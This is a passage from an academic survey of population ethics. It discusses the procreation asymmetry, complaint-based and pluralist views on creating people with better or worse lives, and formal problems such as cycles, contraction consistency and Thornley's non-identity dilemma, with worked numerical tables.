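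The guardian angel test may not convince someone who shares Narveson's doubts. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz admit that if preferring something for Eve's sake just means preferring what is better for her, the test relies on the comparison it was meant to explain. The test may still clarify what comparativists believe, but we would need some other reason to believe it.

Rüger's main objection is that the theory makes whether one outcome is better than another depend on which we choose. Suppose that i will be at 9 whatever we do, and that we can also create j at 10. If an outcome can be better only by being better for someone, then creating j makes the outcome better only if this is better for j. On Arrhenius and Rabinowicz's account, it is better for j if we create j. If we don't, j never exists, so neither outcome is better for j, and it is not true that creating j would have been better. Rüger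 finds this dependence on our choice implausible in itself, and it also makes the theory hard to use, because we would need to know what we were going to do before we could work out what we ought to do.

A comparativist might reply that we can know enough in advance. We know that creating j will be better for j than the alternative, and that nobody will be worse off if we don't. Rüger agrees that these facts count in favour of creating j, although he still rejects the view. But if they do, Arrhenius and Rabinowicz's version of comparativism doesn't support neutrality. Holtug (2001) goes further in *On the value of coming into existence*, arguing that in an important sense never coming into existence can harm a person. If he is right, Eve might have an objection after all.

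We could also have a reason to create Eve if comparativism were false. Parfit thought that her life could be good for her without being better for her than never existing. Rüger rejects comparativism, but he thinks that good lives have impersonal value, so Eve's life would make the outcome better even if it were not better for her.

### Rüger's argument against neutrality

Rüger's argument does not depend on impersonal value. He asks us to compare three outcomes:

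| | i | j |
|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | Ω |
| B | 10 | 7 |
| C | 9 | 10 |

B seems better than A. Moving from A to B raises i's wellbeing from 9 to 10, and the only other change is that j exists with a life well worth living. People who accept neutrality don't think j's existence makes things better, but they should agree that it doesn't make things worse.

C seems better than B. The same two people exist in both, and j gains 3 while i loses only 1. The total rises from 17 to 19 and the average from 8.5 to 9.5, while the gap between the two people falls from 3 to 1.

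If C is better than B and B is better than A, then C is better than A. The only difference between A and C is that C contains j, since i is at 9 in both, so merely adding j makes the outcome better.

The argument doesn't require j's life to be as good as i's. If j were at only 1 in C, we could use a version of B in which i is at 9.1 and j is at 0.5. This B would still be better than A for i, and C would still have a higher total and average than B, with less inequality. We can construct a suitable B whenever j's life in C is above zero.

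A defender of neutrality might say, like Bader, that we can't compare A and B, but this is hard to accept because i is better off in B and nobody is worse off. Thomas regards this as a general difficulty for neutrality. When we try to be neutral about creating happy people, we easily become neutral about too much, including benefits to existing people and the difference between creating good lives and bad ones.

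It is harder to deny that C is better than B, so some philosophers question whether we can combine the two comparisons. Temkin rejects the principle that if one outcome is better than a second, and the second is better than a third, then the first must be better than the third. Johann Frick accepts this principle but thinks that how two outcomes compare can depend on what else is available. A defender of neutrality could then say that B is better than A when we can't choose C, and that C is better than B when we can't choose A. Because these judgements concern different sets of options, we could not combine them to show that C is better than A. Rüger rejects this because he thinks an outcome's goodness depends only on what it contains.

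Even if C is better than A, it doesn't follow that we ought to choose C. We also have to assume, as pluralists and consequentialists do, that the goodness of an outcome gives us a reason to bring it about. Rüger then adds the principle that if we have some reason to choose one option over another, and no reason to choose the other, we are obliged to choose the first.

Rüger considers this principle weak, because any opposing reason, moral or not, prevents it from applying. A couple who would rather not raise a child have such a reason, so the principle doesn't imply that they must have one. But in Pummer's example you have nothing to lose, so it implies that you must create Eve. Rüger is more cautious in the introduction to his thesis, where he remains unsure whether we would be obliged to have children if we knew that their lives would be worth living and other things were equal.

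Some reasons seem to recommend an act without demanding it, which casts doubt on the principle. If you have never eaten a mangosteen, the fact that it is delicious is a reason to try one, but it is odd to say that you are obliged to, even if you have no reason not to. Rüger suggests that the principle is less controversial when our reasons concern other people. But a reason to create Eve may not be like a reason to help someone who exists. A stranger whom you could help without any sacrifice will be worse off if you don't, whereas if you don't create Eve, she will never exist.

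Pummer also rejects an earlier step in the argument, because he doesn't think we are ever required to do something merely because it would make the world better. We must save a drowning child if doing so would only muddy our shoes, but in his view this is because of what could be said from the child's point of view against letting the child die. He can therefore accept that C is better than A and still deny that we ought to create j. But pluralists can't accept his view without giving up one of the two kinds of reason they believe in, and Pummer needs another explanation of why Clare should wait.

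### The procreation asymmetry

Pummer's other button would create Zeke, whose life would contain sixty years of suffering and no happiness. Almost everyone agrees that pressing it would be wrong. If we also think we have no reason to create Eve, we accept the procreation asymmetry, the claim that a bad life is a reason not to create a person, while a good life is no reason to create one.

Frick (2014), in *'Making People Happy, Not Making Happy People'*, thinks that any defence of the asymmetry has to meet two objections. If we shouldn't create Zeke because his life would be bad for him, why isn't the fact that Eve's life would be good for her a reason to create her? And if we have a reason to benefit people by saving their lives, why not also by creating them? The idea that avoiding harm to people matters more than benefiting them doesn't answer these objections. It may explain why the case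 against creating Zeke is stronger than the case for creating Eve. But it can't explain why, as most of us think, we have far more reason to save lives than to create them, since both are benefits.

Another approach is to count only some people's welfare, but it is difficult to decide whose. If we count only those who exist now, Zeke's suffering would be no reason not to create him. If we count everyone who will ever exist, which choice is right depends on what we do. Frick imagines that we must create either J, who will live in agony for 25 years, or K, who will live in agony for 50. Whichever one we create, only that person's suffering counts, so we should have created the other, even though it is surely less bad to create J.

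Ben Bradley discusses a view that counts everyone's suffering but counts happiness only when it goes to choice-independent people. The view implies both halves of the asymmetry, but it doesn't explain why Clare should wait, because neither of her possible children is choice-independent. Theories that consider only complaints have the same problem. Three more recent proposals try to explain the asymmetry while preserving the reason to create the better-off child.

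### Frick's conditional reasons

Frick's own explanation, which he also presents in *Conditional reasons and the procreation asymmetry* (2020), is that our reasons to give people good lives are conditional on their existence. He compares this to promising. You ought to keep any promise you make. You can comply either by keeping the promises you make or by making none, so you have no reason to make a promise just because you could keep it. But if you know you couldn't keep a certain promise, you can comply only by not making it.

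The same reasoning applies to creating people. Suppose we ought to ensure that anyone who exists has a life worth living. We comply whether or not we create Eve, so we have no reason to create her. But Zeke's life would not be worth living if we created him, so we can comply only by not creating him. Bykvist and Campbell (2025), in *Frick's Defence of the Procreation Asymmetry*, question parts of this explanation but consider it more plausible than earlier ones.

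So far, this gives Clare no reason to wait, because either of her children would have a life worth living. Frick therefore adds that when we choose between possible people, we have a reason to create the one whose life would satisfy the relevant standard more fully. This requires the standards for two different children to be of the same kind, which Pummer doubts. If Clare conceives now, her child can't object that someone else would have had a better life. To explain why she should wait, Frick has to compare two lives without regard to whose they are, much as Kumar and Meacham did. He might accept this, since he presents his theory as a middle way between theories based only on effects on particular people and theories based only on totals.

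Frick supports his explanation with the thought that happiness matters because people matter, not the other way round. Aaron (2022) accepts that we should benefit people for their own sake, but denies that this leaves us with no reason to create happy people. Frick needs a further argument, because if we can refuse to create Zeke for Zeke's sake, it is not obvious why we can't create Eve for hers. *Against Conditional Beneficence*, an online essay, raises the related worry that Frick confuses two different distinctions when he separates reasons that concern states of affairs from reasons that concern people. Someone who thinks we have a reason to bring a valuable life into existence can still care about the person who will live it.

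### Pummer's permitting reasons

Pummer distinguishes between reasons that can require us to do something and reasons that can only permit us to do it. Suppose you can stop a boulder from killing a stranger only by putting your legs in its path and losing them. The stranger's life is a reason that would normally require you to help. The loss of your legs makes it permissible not to help, but doesn't make helping wrong. Pummer holds that an act is wrong if requiring reasons favour an alternative on balance and no permitting reason is strong enough to justify the act over that alternative.

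He applies the distinction to creating people as follows:

- The suffering in a life is a requiring reason not to create it.
- The happiness in a life is not a requiring reason to create it.
- The happiness in a life is a permitting reason to create it.

These claims imply that you may create Eve but don't have to, and that you must not create Zeke. Eve's life is unusual, so the permitting reason may not seem necessary in her case. Pummer also describes Amy, who would have sixty happy years and six months of suffering. If her suffering counted against creating her and her happiness didn't count, it would be wrong to create her, or almost anyone else. Because her happiness is a permitting reason, you may create her.

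Now suppose we could instead create Bobby, who would have sixty happy years and no suffering. Amy's suffering still counts against creating her, but her happiness no longer justifies creating her, because Bobby would be just as happy. Pummer can therefore say that creating Amy would be wrong, even though she could not have been better off.

The theory is harder to defend when lives differ only in how much happiness they contain. If Amy would have forty happy years, Bobby would have sixty, and neither would ever suffer, Pummer's claims imply that we may create either of them. He accepts this, and thinks we resist it because we fail to imagine a life without even a moment of boredom or disappointment. But if Amy and Bobby would each also have six months of suffering, Pummer agrees that it seems wrong to create Amy. To explain this, he suggests that happiness can partly cancel the reason against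 creating a person who will suffer. Bobby's twenty additional happy years would weaken the reason against creating him, while the reason against creating Amy would remain at full strength.

These two answers do not fit together well. If neither life would contain any suffering, Pummer's principles permit us to create Amy. Adding a minute's headache to each life makes creating her wrong, because we then have a slight reason against creating her and nothing that justifies choosing her over Bobby. It is hard to see how a minute's pain that both people would suffer could matter so much when the loss of twenty happy years did not. The theory is also less definite when the happier life contains more suffering, as longer lives usually do. Clare should then wait only if the additional happiness cancels enough of the additional suffering.

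If we apply Pummer's theory to the twins, Beth's twenty years are a requiring reason to choose d2, because we could give them to her. Ann would have 21 more happy years than Cathy, but this is only a permitting reason to choose d1. So d1 may be permissible, depending on how we weigh the two reasons, which Pummer leaves open. But if none of the children would suffer, we could never be required to choose d1, however long Ann would live.

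### Aaron's appeal to preventing the bad

In *A Less Bad Theory of the Procreation Asymmetry and the Non-Identity Problem*, Aaron (2023) proposes that we have moral reasons to prevent what is bad for individuals, but none to promote what is good for them. On this view, Zeke's suffering is a reason not to create him, but Eve's happiness is no reason to create her.

Aaron explains why we should create better-off people by counting unfulfilled potential as bad. Suppose we can create either someone who will die at thirty or someone else who will die at seventy, and neither will ever feel pain. The shorter life falls further below what a human life can be, which is a misfortune for the person who lives it, even though that person could not have lived longer.

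Aaron measures potential by the kind of being someone is. He describes a boy whose congenital disease will kill him at fifteen and limit his well-being to that of a contented dog. The boy fulfils his own potential as completely as the dog fulfils its own. But we think the boy is very unfortunate and the dog is not, which makes sense if we compare the boy with other human beings.

This also gives us a reason to help people who already exist, since making their lives better reduces their unfulfilled potential. Aaron considers the possibility that there is no upper limit to how good a human life can be, so that some potential always remains unfulfilled. He then has to explain why a person who dies at fifteen is less fortunate than one who has 150 happy years, if both could have had infinitely more. He suggests giving less weight to levels of well-being that people are less likely to reach. The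 person who dies at fifteen misses many levels that people often reach, while the older person misses only levels that people very rarely reach.

But if every life leaves some potential unfulfilled, we have a reason not to create anyone, including Eve. According to Pummer, Aaron also distinguishes requiring from permitting reasons, so he can say that the happiness in a life may make creating that life permissible. Pummer still thinks that theories like this one forbid too much. He imagines that opening your fridge will somehow create an adult in a remote place who will have one pleasant, painless day and die peacefully at sunset. If falling short of human potential is a significant reason against creating someone, it seems you should leave the fridge closed, but Pummer thinks you may open it. Aaron could give less weight to unfulfilled potential, but then it would give Clare a weaker reason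 to wait.

Aaron's theory also does not support d2 for the twins, because d1 contains one more year of life and so leaves slightly less potential unfulfilled. It makes no difference to this comparison that Beth could have lived longer and Cathy could not. Aaron calls unfulfilled potential a misfortune for the person who has it, but his measure of it does not depend on who that person is.

### Complaints about bad lives

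Rüger does not try to defend the whole procreation asymmetry, because he thinks that good lives are a reason to create people. But he agrees that bad lives have a special importance, and illustrates it with this choice:

| | i | j |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | −9 |
| B | Ω | Ω |

Total welfare is 1 in A and 0 in B, so A is slightly better if we judge goodness by the total. Many people would still choose B, because A includes someone with a life of suffering. Complaints, as originally defined, can't explain this choice, because j has a complaint only if j would have been better off in B, and Rüger denies that anyone can be better off by never existing.

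He therefore extends the definition so that a person who exists in the chosen outcome also has a complaint if their lifetime welfare is below zero and would not have been below zero in another available outcome. In B, j has no welfare level, so j has a complaint against A. The complaint is that we gave j a life of suffering when we could have avoided doing so. This doesn't imply that B would have been better for j.

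Someone might object that Rüger has just built the answer he wanted into the definition. In *Asymmetries in the Value of Existence*, Nebel explores a view that would give a similar result, on which a miserable life is worse for a person than never existing, but a happy life is not better. If that is true, j's complaint is much more like Beth's, because both fare worse than they would have under another option. Rüger can't use this explanation, since he rejects all comparisons between existence and non-existence. But he can point out that his extension keeps the most important part of the original idea, which is that the person who complains is real and the complaint is about that person's own life.

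Rüger gives no formula for the size of j's complaint. A natural measure is how far j's welfare is below zero, which makes the complaint 9. A pluralist can then say that we should choose B, because a complaint of 9 outweighs a gain of 1 in the total. This measure also gives the right answer about J and K. Either would have a complaint if created, but K's would be larger, so we should create J.

The result is a weaker asymmetry. Creating someone with a bad life would make the outcome worse and give that person a complaint, so we have two reasons not to do it. We have only one reason to create someone with a good life, which is that it would make the outcome better. Rüger admits that this won't satisfy people who accept the full asymmetry, because it still implies that you ought to create Eve. But it explains why a bad life at −10 should count for more than a good life at 10.

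The weaker asymmetry also avoids a problem for theories on which only complaints count. Suppose we could create billions of very happy people on an uninhabited planet, but one other person there would have a life slightly below zero. That person would have a complaint, but nobody would if we left the planet empty. If only complaints count, it would be wrong to create these people, however happy the others would be. Pummer finds this implausibly extreme. He suspects that the happiness of billions could justify even creating Zeke, with his sixty years of suffering, if we could not create them without him.

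Pummer doesn't think we could justify creating Zeke for the sake of people whose lives would be only marginally happy, no matter how many there were. Rüger's theory may imply that we could. He assumes, for simplicity, that the goodness of an outcome is its total welfare, and enough marginally happy lives would make that total as large as we like. If a sufficiently large gain in goodness can outweigh any complaint, it can outweigh Zeke's. To avoid this implication, Rüger would have to adopt a different theory of goodness or limit how far goodness can outweigh a complaint as serious as Zeke's.

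## What happens when there are three or more options

Whether someone has a complaint depends on what else we could have chosen. With two options, a complaint against one can only be a reason to choose the other, but with three we have to decide which of the others it is a reason to choose. Suppose that a person, i, is worse off in A than in C, and never exists in B. The complaint i would have against A is a reason to choose C instead. It is less clearly a reason to choose B, since i would not exist to benefit from that choice.

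In *The Dual Reason-Giving Force of Welfare*, Harney (2025) distinguishes two readings of such reasons. On the pairwise reading, i's complaint counts against A only when we compare A with C. On the set-wise reading, it counts against A when we compare A with any other available option, including B. Each reading avoids a problem that the other has.

### Cycles

The pairwise reading may seem more natural, but in this example of Harney's it leaves us with no acceptable choice:

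| | Ali | Bel | Cam | Complaint when all three are available |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 50 | Ω | Bel, 50 |
| B | Ω | 100 | 50 | Cam, 50 |
| C | 50 | Ω | 100 | Ali, 50 |

Rüger used a cycle like this against the idea that an outcome's goodness depends on who would exist in the alternative. Here the cycle is a problem for the idea that we have moral reason to avoid complaints. The three outcomes are equally good, so only complaints can give us reason to prefer one to another. We ought to prefer B to A because of Bel, C to B because of Cam, and A to C because of Ali. Whatever we choose, there is another option we ought to have chosen instead.

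Otsuka imagines that we face such choices one after another. We exchange A for B, then B for C, then C for A, each time to avoid someone's complaint, and end up back at A. He replies that anyone who can make all these exchanges has three options, not two, and may choose any of them, since the complaints against them are equal.

This reply depends on the set-wise reading, because the cycle disappears only if Bel's complaint also counts against A when we compare A with C, where Bel doesn't exist. Someone could consider all three outcomes and still think that Bel's complaint favours only B, which would leave the cycle in place. Harney therefore adopts the set-wise reading.

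It also assumes that we know which exchanges are coming. If we learn of C only after giving up A for good, we have just two options, and Cam's complaint decides between them. Unexpectedly going in a circle is harmless in this example because the exchanges themselves involve no loss. If each one involved a small loss, we could end up with something much worse than what we started with.

### Contraction consistency and improvable lives

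On the set-wise reading, we may choose A when all three options are available. If we remove C, Bel still has a complaint against A, but nobody has one against B, so A becomes wrong. This violates contraction consistency, the principle that an option permissible in a larger set stays permissible when other options are removed. The principle is attractive because violating it often looks confused. Rüger imagines someone who chooses chocolate ice cream over banana and strawberry, then switches to strawberry after hearing that the banana has run out.

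In the cycle, the violation seems harmless. Rüger also considers a case in which it is harder to accept:

| | i | j | k | Total | Complaint when all three are available |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 5 | Ω | 14 | i, 1 |
| B | Ω | 5 | 8 | 13 | none |
| C | 10 | Ω | Ω | 10 | none |

If we can choose only A or B, nobody has a complaint, and A is better by 1, so we ought to choose A. Adding C gives i a complaint against A. C has the lowest total and we would not choose it, but i's complaint might now mean that we ought to choose B instead of A. We would then decline to create i, who would have had a life well worth living, because that life could have been slightly better. Rüger borrows Johann Frick's description of i as a "victim of his own complaint", but points out that i cannot be a victim in B because he does not exist there.

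A pluralist could reply that a complaint of 1 is too small to outweigh a loss of 1 in the total. Suppose instead that j is at 35 in both A and B, and that i would be at 29 in C. The totals for A, B and C are then 44, 43 and 29, and i has a complaint of 20 against A. Choosing B over A would avoid this complaint but lower the total by 1, as choosing d2 does in the twins case. Anyone who chooses d2 because 20 outweighs 1 must also choose B here, or find a difference between the two complaints other than their size.

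Choosing d2 gives Beth her twenty years, while B gives i nothing. Otsuka can choose A because he gives little weight to the complaints of people who need not have existed, but Rüger can't because he gives those complaints full weight.

The general difficulty is known as the problem of improvable life avoidance, a name Rüger takes from Ross (2015), in *Rethinking the person-affecting principle*, a critique of Temkin's views. Rüger adapts this version from Ross, with e standing for a small amount:

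| | i | j | k | l | Complaint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 5 | Ω | Ω | j, 4 |
| B | 9 | 9 | Ω | Ω | i, 1 |
| C | Ω | Ω | 9 − e | 9 − e | none |

B is the best outcome, but i would have a complaint against it. If we choose C to avoid that complaint, we replace two people with two others who are slightly worse off. Rüger thinks we might accept this, since anyone who takes complaints seriously must be willing to accept some loss of well-being to avoid them. He also has an answer that avoids this loss. We could give i the missing point only by choosing A, which would leave j four points worse off. By Scanlon's test, i can't reasonably object to B, so we may choose it.

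That answer fails in the earlier case, where C is the option that would satisfy i and nobody would have a complaint against it. So Rüger defends the violation of contraction consistency directly, using an example from the economist Amartya Sen. Suppose good manners forbid you to take the largest slice of cake. If the host offers a small, a medium and a large slice, you may take the medium one. If the large slice is gone, you have to take the small one. This makes sense because the medium slice is now the largest on offer.

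We can't allow every redescription of this kind, or the person ordering ice cream could defend the switch by saying that chocolate-without-banana is a different dessert. Rüger therefore adopts Broome's rule that outcomes count as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. He thinks A passes this test, because choosing A wrongs i when C is available but not when B is the only alternative. If these are two different options, contraction consistency does not require us to treat them alike. Otsuka, who defends his own view in a similar way, adds that if someone insists that they are the same option, we should conclude that the principle is false.

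The defence shows that changing our choice when C is added need not be irrational, but not that moving from A to B is right. The polite guest leaves the largest slice for somebody else, whereas we would avoid i's complaint by preventing i from existing. Like Adams's complaining creature, i would gain nothing from that. On the pairwise reading, i's complaint counts in favour of only C, whose total is much lower, and A is still better than B. So we may create i on this reading, but it doesn't settle what we should do about Ali, Bel and Cam.

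### Downward spirals

If we are willing to accept a worse outcome to avoid a complaint, we may have to do so more than once. Parfit used sequences of two steps to argue against giving complaints any weight. The following numbers illustrate the problem:

| | Ann | Beth | Cathy | Dana | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 80 | 40 | Ω | Ω | 120 |
| Second | Ω | 70 | 30 | Ω | 100 |
| Third | Ω | Ω | 60 | 20 | 80 |

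Beth has a complaint of 30 against the first outcome, and Cathy has a complaint of 30 against the second. If a complaint of 30 outweighs a loss of 20 in the total, we should prefer the second outcome to the first and the third to the second. But the total in the third outcome is 40 lower than in the first, and no one in the first would be better off in the third.

The set-wise reading lets pluralists avoid the problem raised by short sequences. The second outcome has a complaint against it as large as Beth's and a lower total than the first, so we can set it aside. We then have to weigh a complaint of 30 against a loss of 40, and a complaint can outweigh a loss of 20 without outweighing a loss of 40.

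Otsuka constructs a sequence in which each step costs almost nothing. It has 4,901 rows, and the numbers are years of life:

| | Longer life | Shorter life |
|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | Ann, 70 | Beth, 50 |
| Row 2 | Beth, 69.99 | Cathy, 49.99 |
| Row 3 | Cathy, 69.98 | Dana, 49.98 |
| … | … | … |
| Row 4,901 | Zwerda, 21 | Zyta, 1 |

In every row but the last, the person with the shorter life would have had the longer life in the next row, and so has a complaint of 19.99 years. Moving down one row satisfies that complaint and takes a hundredth of a year from each of the two lives, or about a week in total. If a complaint of nearly twenty years can't justify the loss of a week, it seems to have hardly any weight. If it can, we should prefer each row to the one above it. If our preferences are transitive, we should also prefer the last row to the first, giving up 98 of 120 years.

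Otsuka replies that we should choose the first row. Moving from row 1 to row 2 avoids Beth's complaint but creates an equally large one for Cathy, so we lose a week for nothing. Only the last row is free of complaints, but it is far too bad for that to justify choosing it. He adds that Beth, even with her complaint unsatisfied, lives much longer than anyone in the last row. But if the sequence contains only the first three rows, the third is just two weeks worse than the first, and he thinks it reasonable to choose it.

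So Otsuka's verdict must change somewhere between 3 and 4,901 rows. However many rows there are, the middle ones are ruled out, and we must choose between the first and the last. If there are N rows, the last contains 0.02 × (N − 1) fewer years than the first. Suppose avoiding a complaint of 19.99 is worth half a year of total life. We should then choose the last row if there are 25 rows and the first if there are 27. Otsuka gives no figure, and there may be no precise one. Beth's longer life can't explain where his verdict changes, because with 2,001 rows or fewer, someone in the last row lives at least as long as she does.

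The change in itself isn't a serious objection. Anyone who would give up some good to avoid a complaint, but not all of it, must stop at some point, and near that point the reasons on each side are almost equal. It is stranger that adding rows we don't choose causes the change. With 25 rows we choose row 25, but with 27 we go back to row 1. To explain this, Otsuka has to say again that an option is no longer the same once someone has a complaint against it.

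His verdict about three rows is also hard to reconcile with his verdict about the three pairs of twins. He rejected the third pair partly because Beth would not exist to benefit, and she doesn't exist in row 3 either. The loss in the earlier case was two years instead of two weeks, but if choosing an option without Beth does nothing to satisfy her complaint, even two weeks seems too great a loss.

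This problem gets worse if we give complaints more weight. If we count a complaint as equal to a loss of the same size in the total, we should choose the last row even when there are 1,000 rows. The two people in that row live to about 60 and 40 instead of 70 and 50, and Beth has gained nothing.

If we return to the pairwise reading, so that Beth's complaint counts only in favour of row 2, we get another cycle. With three rows, we should prefer row 2 to row 1 for Beth's sake, row 3 to row 2 for Cathy's, and row 1 to row 3 because row 1 is better and no one exists in both. Anyone who reads complaints this way needs a rule for choosing when the comparisons conflict.

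### Podgorski's tournament

Abelard Podgorski, who thinks that complaints explain what we may do, has proposed such a rule. He compares options two at a time, as if they were competitors in a tournament, and uses the results to decide which are permissible. Thornley (2023), in *Papers in Population Ethics*, sets out the procedure. To compare two options, we take these steps:

1. Add up the complaints against each option. People who exist in both complain about whatever they lose compared with the other option. People who exist only in this one complain if their lives are bad, by the amount their welfare is below zero.
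2. Subtract the answers to those complaints. Each person who exists only in this option and has a good life provides an answer equal to their welfare. The result can't fall below zero.
3. Compare what remains. The option with the smaller unanswered total defeats the other. If the totals are equal, neither defeats the other.

We then look at all the results together. Option A covers option B if A defeats B and also defeats every option that B defeats. We may choose any option that no other option covers.

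The covering rule deals with cycles. Without answers, the case of Ali, Bel and Cam would be a cycle, in which B defeats A, C defeats B and A defeats C. B doesn't cover A, because A defeats C and B does not. The same is true of the other two pairs, so we could choose any of the three. Once we include answers, there is no cycle. For example, Bel's complaint of 50 against A is smaller than the answer of 100 from Ali, who would not exist in B.

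Podgorski's procedure also lets us create people whose lives could have been better. In Rüger's first case, i has a complaint of 1 against A when we compare A with C, but j's life at welfare level 5 offsets that complaint. No option defeats any other, so we may choose A. In the version adapted from Ross, B defeats A, but neither B nor C defeats the other, so we may choose B.

The answers are so powerful, however, that complaints have little effect. In the twins case, Ann's 71 years more than answer Beth's complaint of 20, so we may choose d1. When everyone would have a good life, one option can defeat another only if its total welfare is higher. (The losses people suffer in the defeated option, minus the welfare of those who exist only there, must exceed the corresponding figure for the winner. The difference between the two figures is exactly the difference in total welfare.) So a complaint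 can never require us to choose the one with less welfare from two such options, which is what supporters of d2 want. In Otsuka's long sequence, no row defeats any other, and we may choose even the last.

Harney objects to this feature, which he also finds in some related theories:

| | Ali | Bel | Cam | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1,001 | Ω | 1,002 |
| B | 1,000 | Ω | 1 | 1,001 |

Ali loses 999 points in A, but A's total is higher by 1, so his loss gives us no reason to avoid A. Harney believes that people's gains and losses matter as well as their levels of welfare, and he thinks this amounts to giving up the belief about gains and losses whenever we compare two outcomes. He also thinks it solves the problem of improvable lives in the wrong way. In Rüger's case, i's complaint about having 9 instead of 10 disappears because j also exists, even though nothing about i's own life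 has changed.

A pluralist might keep the covering rule but use a different test for defeat, on which d2 defeats d1 because 20 outweighs 1. Two of Harney's other objections would still apply. The tournament identifies the permissible options but doesn't rank the others, so it can't guide someone who is going to choose wrongly and could do so in a better or worse way. It also leaves out how strong the reasons are. Suppose we judge defeat by complaints alone and change the cycle so that Bel would lose 90 in A, while Cam would lose only 1 in B and Ali only 1 in C. Each option still defeats one other and loses to one other, so the covering rule would treat all three alike.

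Thornley finds a different fault, using three options:

| | Amy | Bobby |
|---|---|---|
| First | 100 | Ω |
| Second | 0 | 2 |
| Third | Ω | 1 |

If only the first two options are available, Amy has a complaint of 100 against the second. Bobby's life offsets 2 of this, leaving 98, so we must choose the first. If the third is also available, the second defeats it, because Bobby would be slightly worse off in the third. But the first doesn't defeat the third, because they have nobody in common and both lives are good. The first therefore no longer covers the second, and the second becomes permissible. We may then reduce Amy from 100 to 0 to create Bobby at 2, simply because we could have created him alone at 1. Thornley calls this the problem of impairable-life acceptance. Podgorski acknowledged that cases with this structure are tricky, but Thornley thinks this verdict is very hard to accept,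 especially for someone who cares about complaints.

Further repairs may only replace one problem with another. Campbell considers theories that explain the procreation asymmetry by saying that, in certain contexts, an act is wrong only if it results in harm. Every such theory provably leads to a worse form of the improvable-life problem, an absurd form of sadism, permission to allow unlimited harm, or situations in which every option is wrong. The result does not apply directly to Rüger, who rejects the half of the asymmetry that concerns good lives.

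### Thornley's dilemma

*A Non-Identity Dilemma for Person-Affecting Views* (Thornley 2024) gives a broader argument against any view on which, other things being equal, we may create people with good lives but don't have to. In cases like Clare's, narrow versions of these views permit us to create either the better-off or the worse-off of two possible people, while wide versions require us to create the better-off one if we have to create one of them.

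The argument against narrow views begins with a choice between creating Amy at 1 and creating Bobby at 100, and then adds a third option. EJT (2024), in *My favourite arguments against person-affecting views*, an online essay by Thornley, uses these numbers:

| | Amy | Bobby |
|---|---|---|
| Option 1 | 1 | Ω |
| Option 2 | Ω | 100 |
| Option 3 | 10 | 10 |

Narrow views permit options 1 and 2 when there is no third. When option 3 is available, they must accept at least one of the following:

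- Option 1 is still permissible. We may then leave Amy at 1, although option 3 would be better for her, would add only a person with a good life, and would make the two equally well off.
- Option 3 is permissible. We may then reduce Bobby from 100 to 10 in order to create Amy with a mediocre life.
- Only option 2 is permissible. Adding option 3, which it would be wrong to choose, has then made it wrong to choose option 1.

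Joe Horton's theory leads to the first result. On his view, an act is wrong if someone can reasonably object to it. But Amy can't reasonably object to option 1 by pointing to an alternative that is open to reasonable objection. Bobby can reasonably object to option 3, because he could have been at 100. So option 1 is permissible and option 3 is wrong. Thornley shows that the theory gives the same verdicts even if Amy and Bobby would both be at 49 in option 3. It would then be permissible to create Amy with a life barely worth living, but wrong to give her a much better life that is as good as Bobby's.

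Podgorski's rules lead to the second result. Option 2 defeats option 3 but not option 1, which option 3 does defeat. So option 2 doesn't cover option 3, and we may choose either of them.

The third result may be easier to defend, since Rüger accepts something similar when the addition of C makes it wrong to choose A. Amy has no complaint about being at 1 if the only alternative is Bobby's existence. She does have a complaint if she could have been at 10, and this is a morally relevant change in option 1. Thornley responds with a case involving a lever. Moving it to the right selects option 3, while moving it to the left lets us go on to choose between options 1 and 2. Suppose we move it to the left and it sticks there. A narrow view seems to imply that we may now choose option 1, even though choosing it was wrong while option 3 was still available.

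A defender could say that Amy's complaint depends on all the options we had at the start, so she can still point out that we could have moved the lever to the right. This prevents us from making a wrong choice permissible by discarding alternatives first, but it means we can't judge the remaining options without knowing how we came to have them.

Wide views avoid all three results, because option 2 is the only permissible one whether or not option 3 is available. Their difficulty arises when we first decide whether to create Amy at 1 and later decide whether to create Bobby at 100. On a wide view, each choice taken alone is optional. But if we create Amy and then decline to create Bobby, the result is the same as if we had chosen Amy over Bobby, which wide views forbid.

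Suppose a wide view permits this sequence. Thornley imagines that one lever controls whether Amy exists and another controls whether Bobby exists. The view lets us pull the first lever to create Amy and then the second to prevent Bobby's existence. But if someone ties the levers together, so that we must pull both or neither, pulling both becomes wrong. It is hard to see why tying them together should make this difference. Permitting the sequence also weakens the explanation of why Clare should wait. Having a child now does not usually prevent a woman from having another later, so Clare's situation may be closer to two choices than to one. If so, she could have a child now, later decide against a second, and do nothing wrong.

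If a wide view forbids the sequence, our past choices about children limit our later ones. Thornley imagines a friend who asks us whether to have a child. To answer, we would need to know about the friend's earlier decisions as well as how well the child's life would go. If the friend already has a child whose life is worse than the new child's would be, the friend must have the new child to avoid acting wrongly. If the friend once declined to have a child who would have been happier than the new child, the friend must not have the new child.

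Past choices often affect what we ought to do. If I make a promise, for example, I owe something to the person I made it to. But creating Amy doesn't give her or anyone else a claim to Bobby's existence. Alternatively, the sequence might be wrong only if, when we made the first choice, we foresaw the second or already intended to decline it. Thornley replies that what we foresaw or intended makes no difference to Amy or Bobby, and that such a rule would encourage people to stay ignorant to keep more options open.

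Among pluralists, the dilemma is a problem for Otsuka, who thinks that we needn't create anyone but have reason to prefer the longer-lived of two possible people. Rüger avoids it because he thinks we ought to create both Amy and Bobby if nothing counts against doing so. When we can create only one of them, he chooses Bobby, whether or not option 3 is available. Thornley also concludes that we are sometimes required to create people with good lives, but emphasises that other things are far from equal for actual parents. Even with this requirement, Rüger still has difficulty with i, because on his view the complaint of someone who could have had a slightly better life counts in favour of an outcome in which that person never lives.

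## How much weight each reason should have

Whether pluralists should choose d2 for the twins depends on how much goodness they would give up to avoid Beth's complaint. Rüger says only that they must be willing to give up some goodness, but not an unlimited amount. He thinks finding the right weight between these limits is a formidable challenge for any pluralist.

The simplest proposal is that each point of complaint is worth k points of total welfare. In the permutation case, we should then choose B even if i's level in A were raised above 10, as long as the increase was less than 5k. For the twins, we should choose d2 if 20k is more than 1, which means k must be above 0.05.

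Chappell tentatively gives creating a life between 0.2 and 0.8 times the weight of saving one, which suggests a possible range. In a choice between two options, giving a weight of w to people who exist in only one of them is equivalent to setting k at (1 − w)/w. The table shows how long Ann would have to live before d1 became the right choice.

| w | k | We should choose d1 if Ann would live beyond |
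|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.25 | 75 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 90 |
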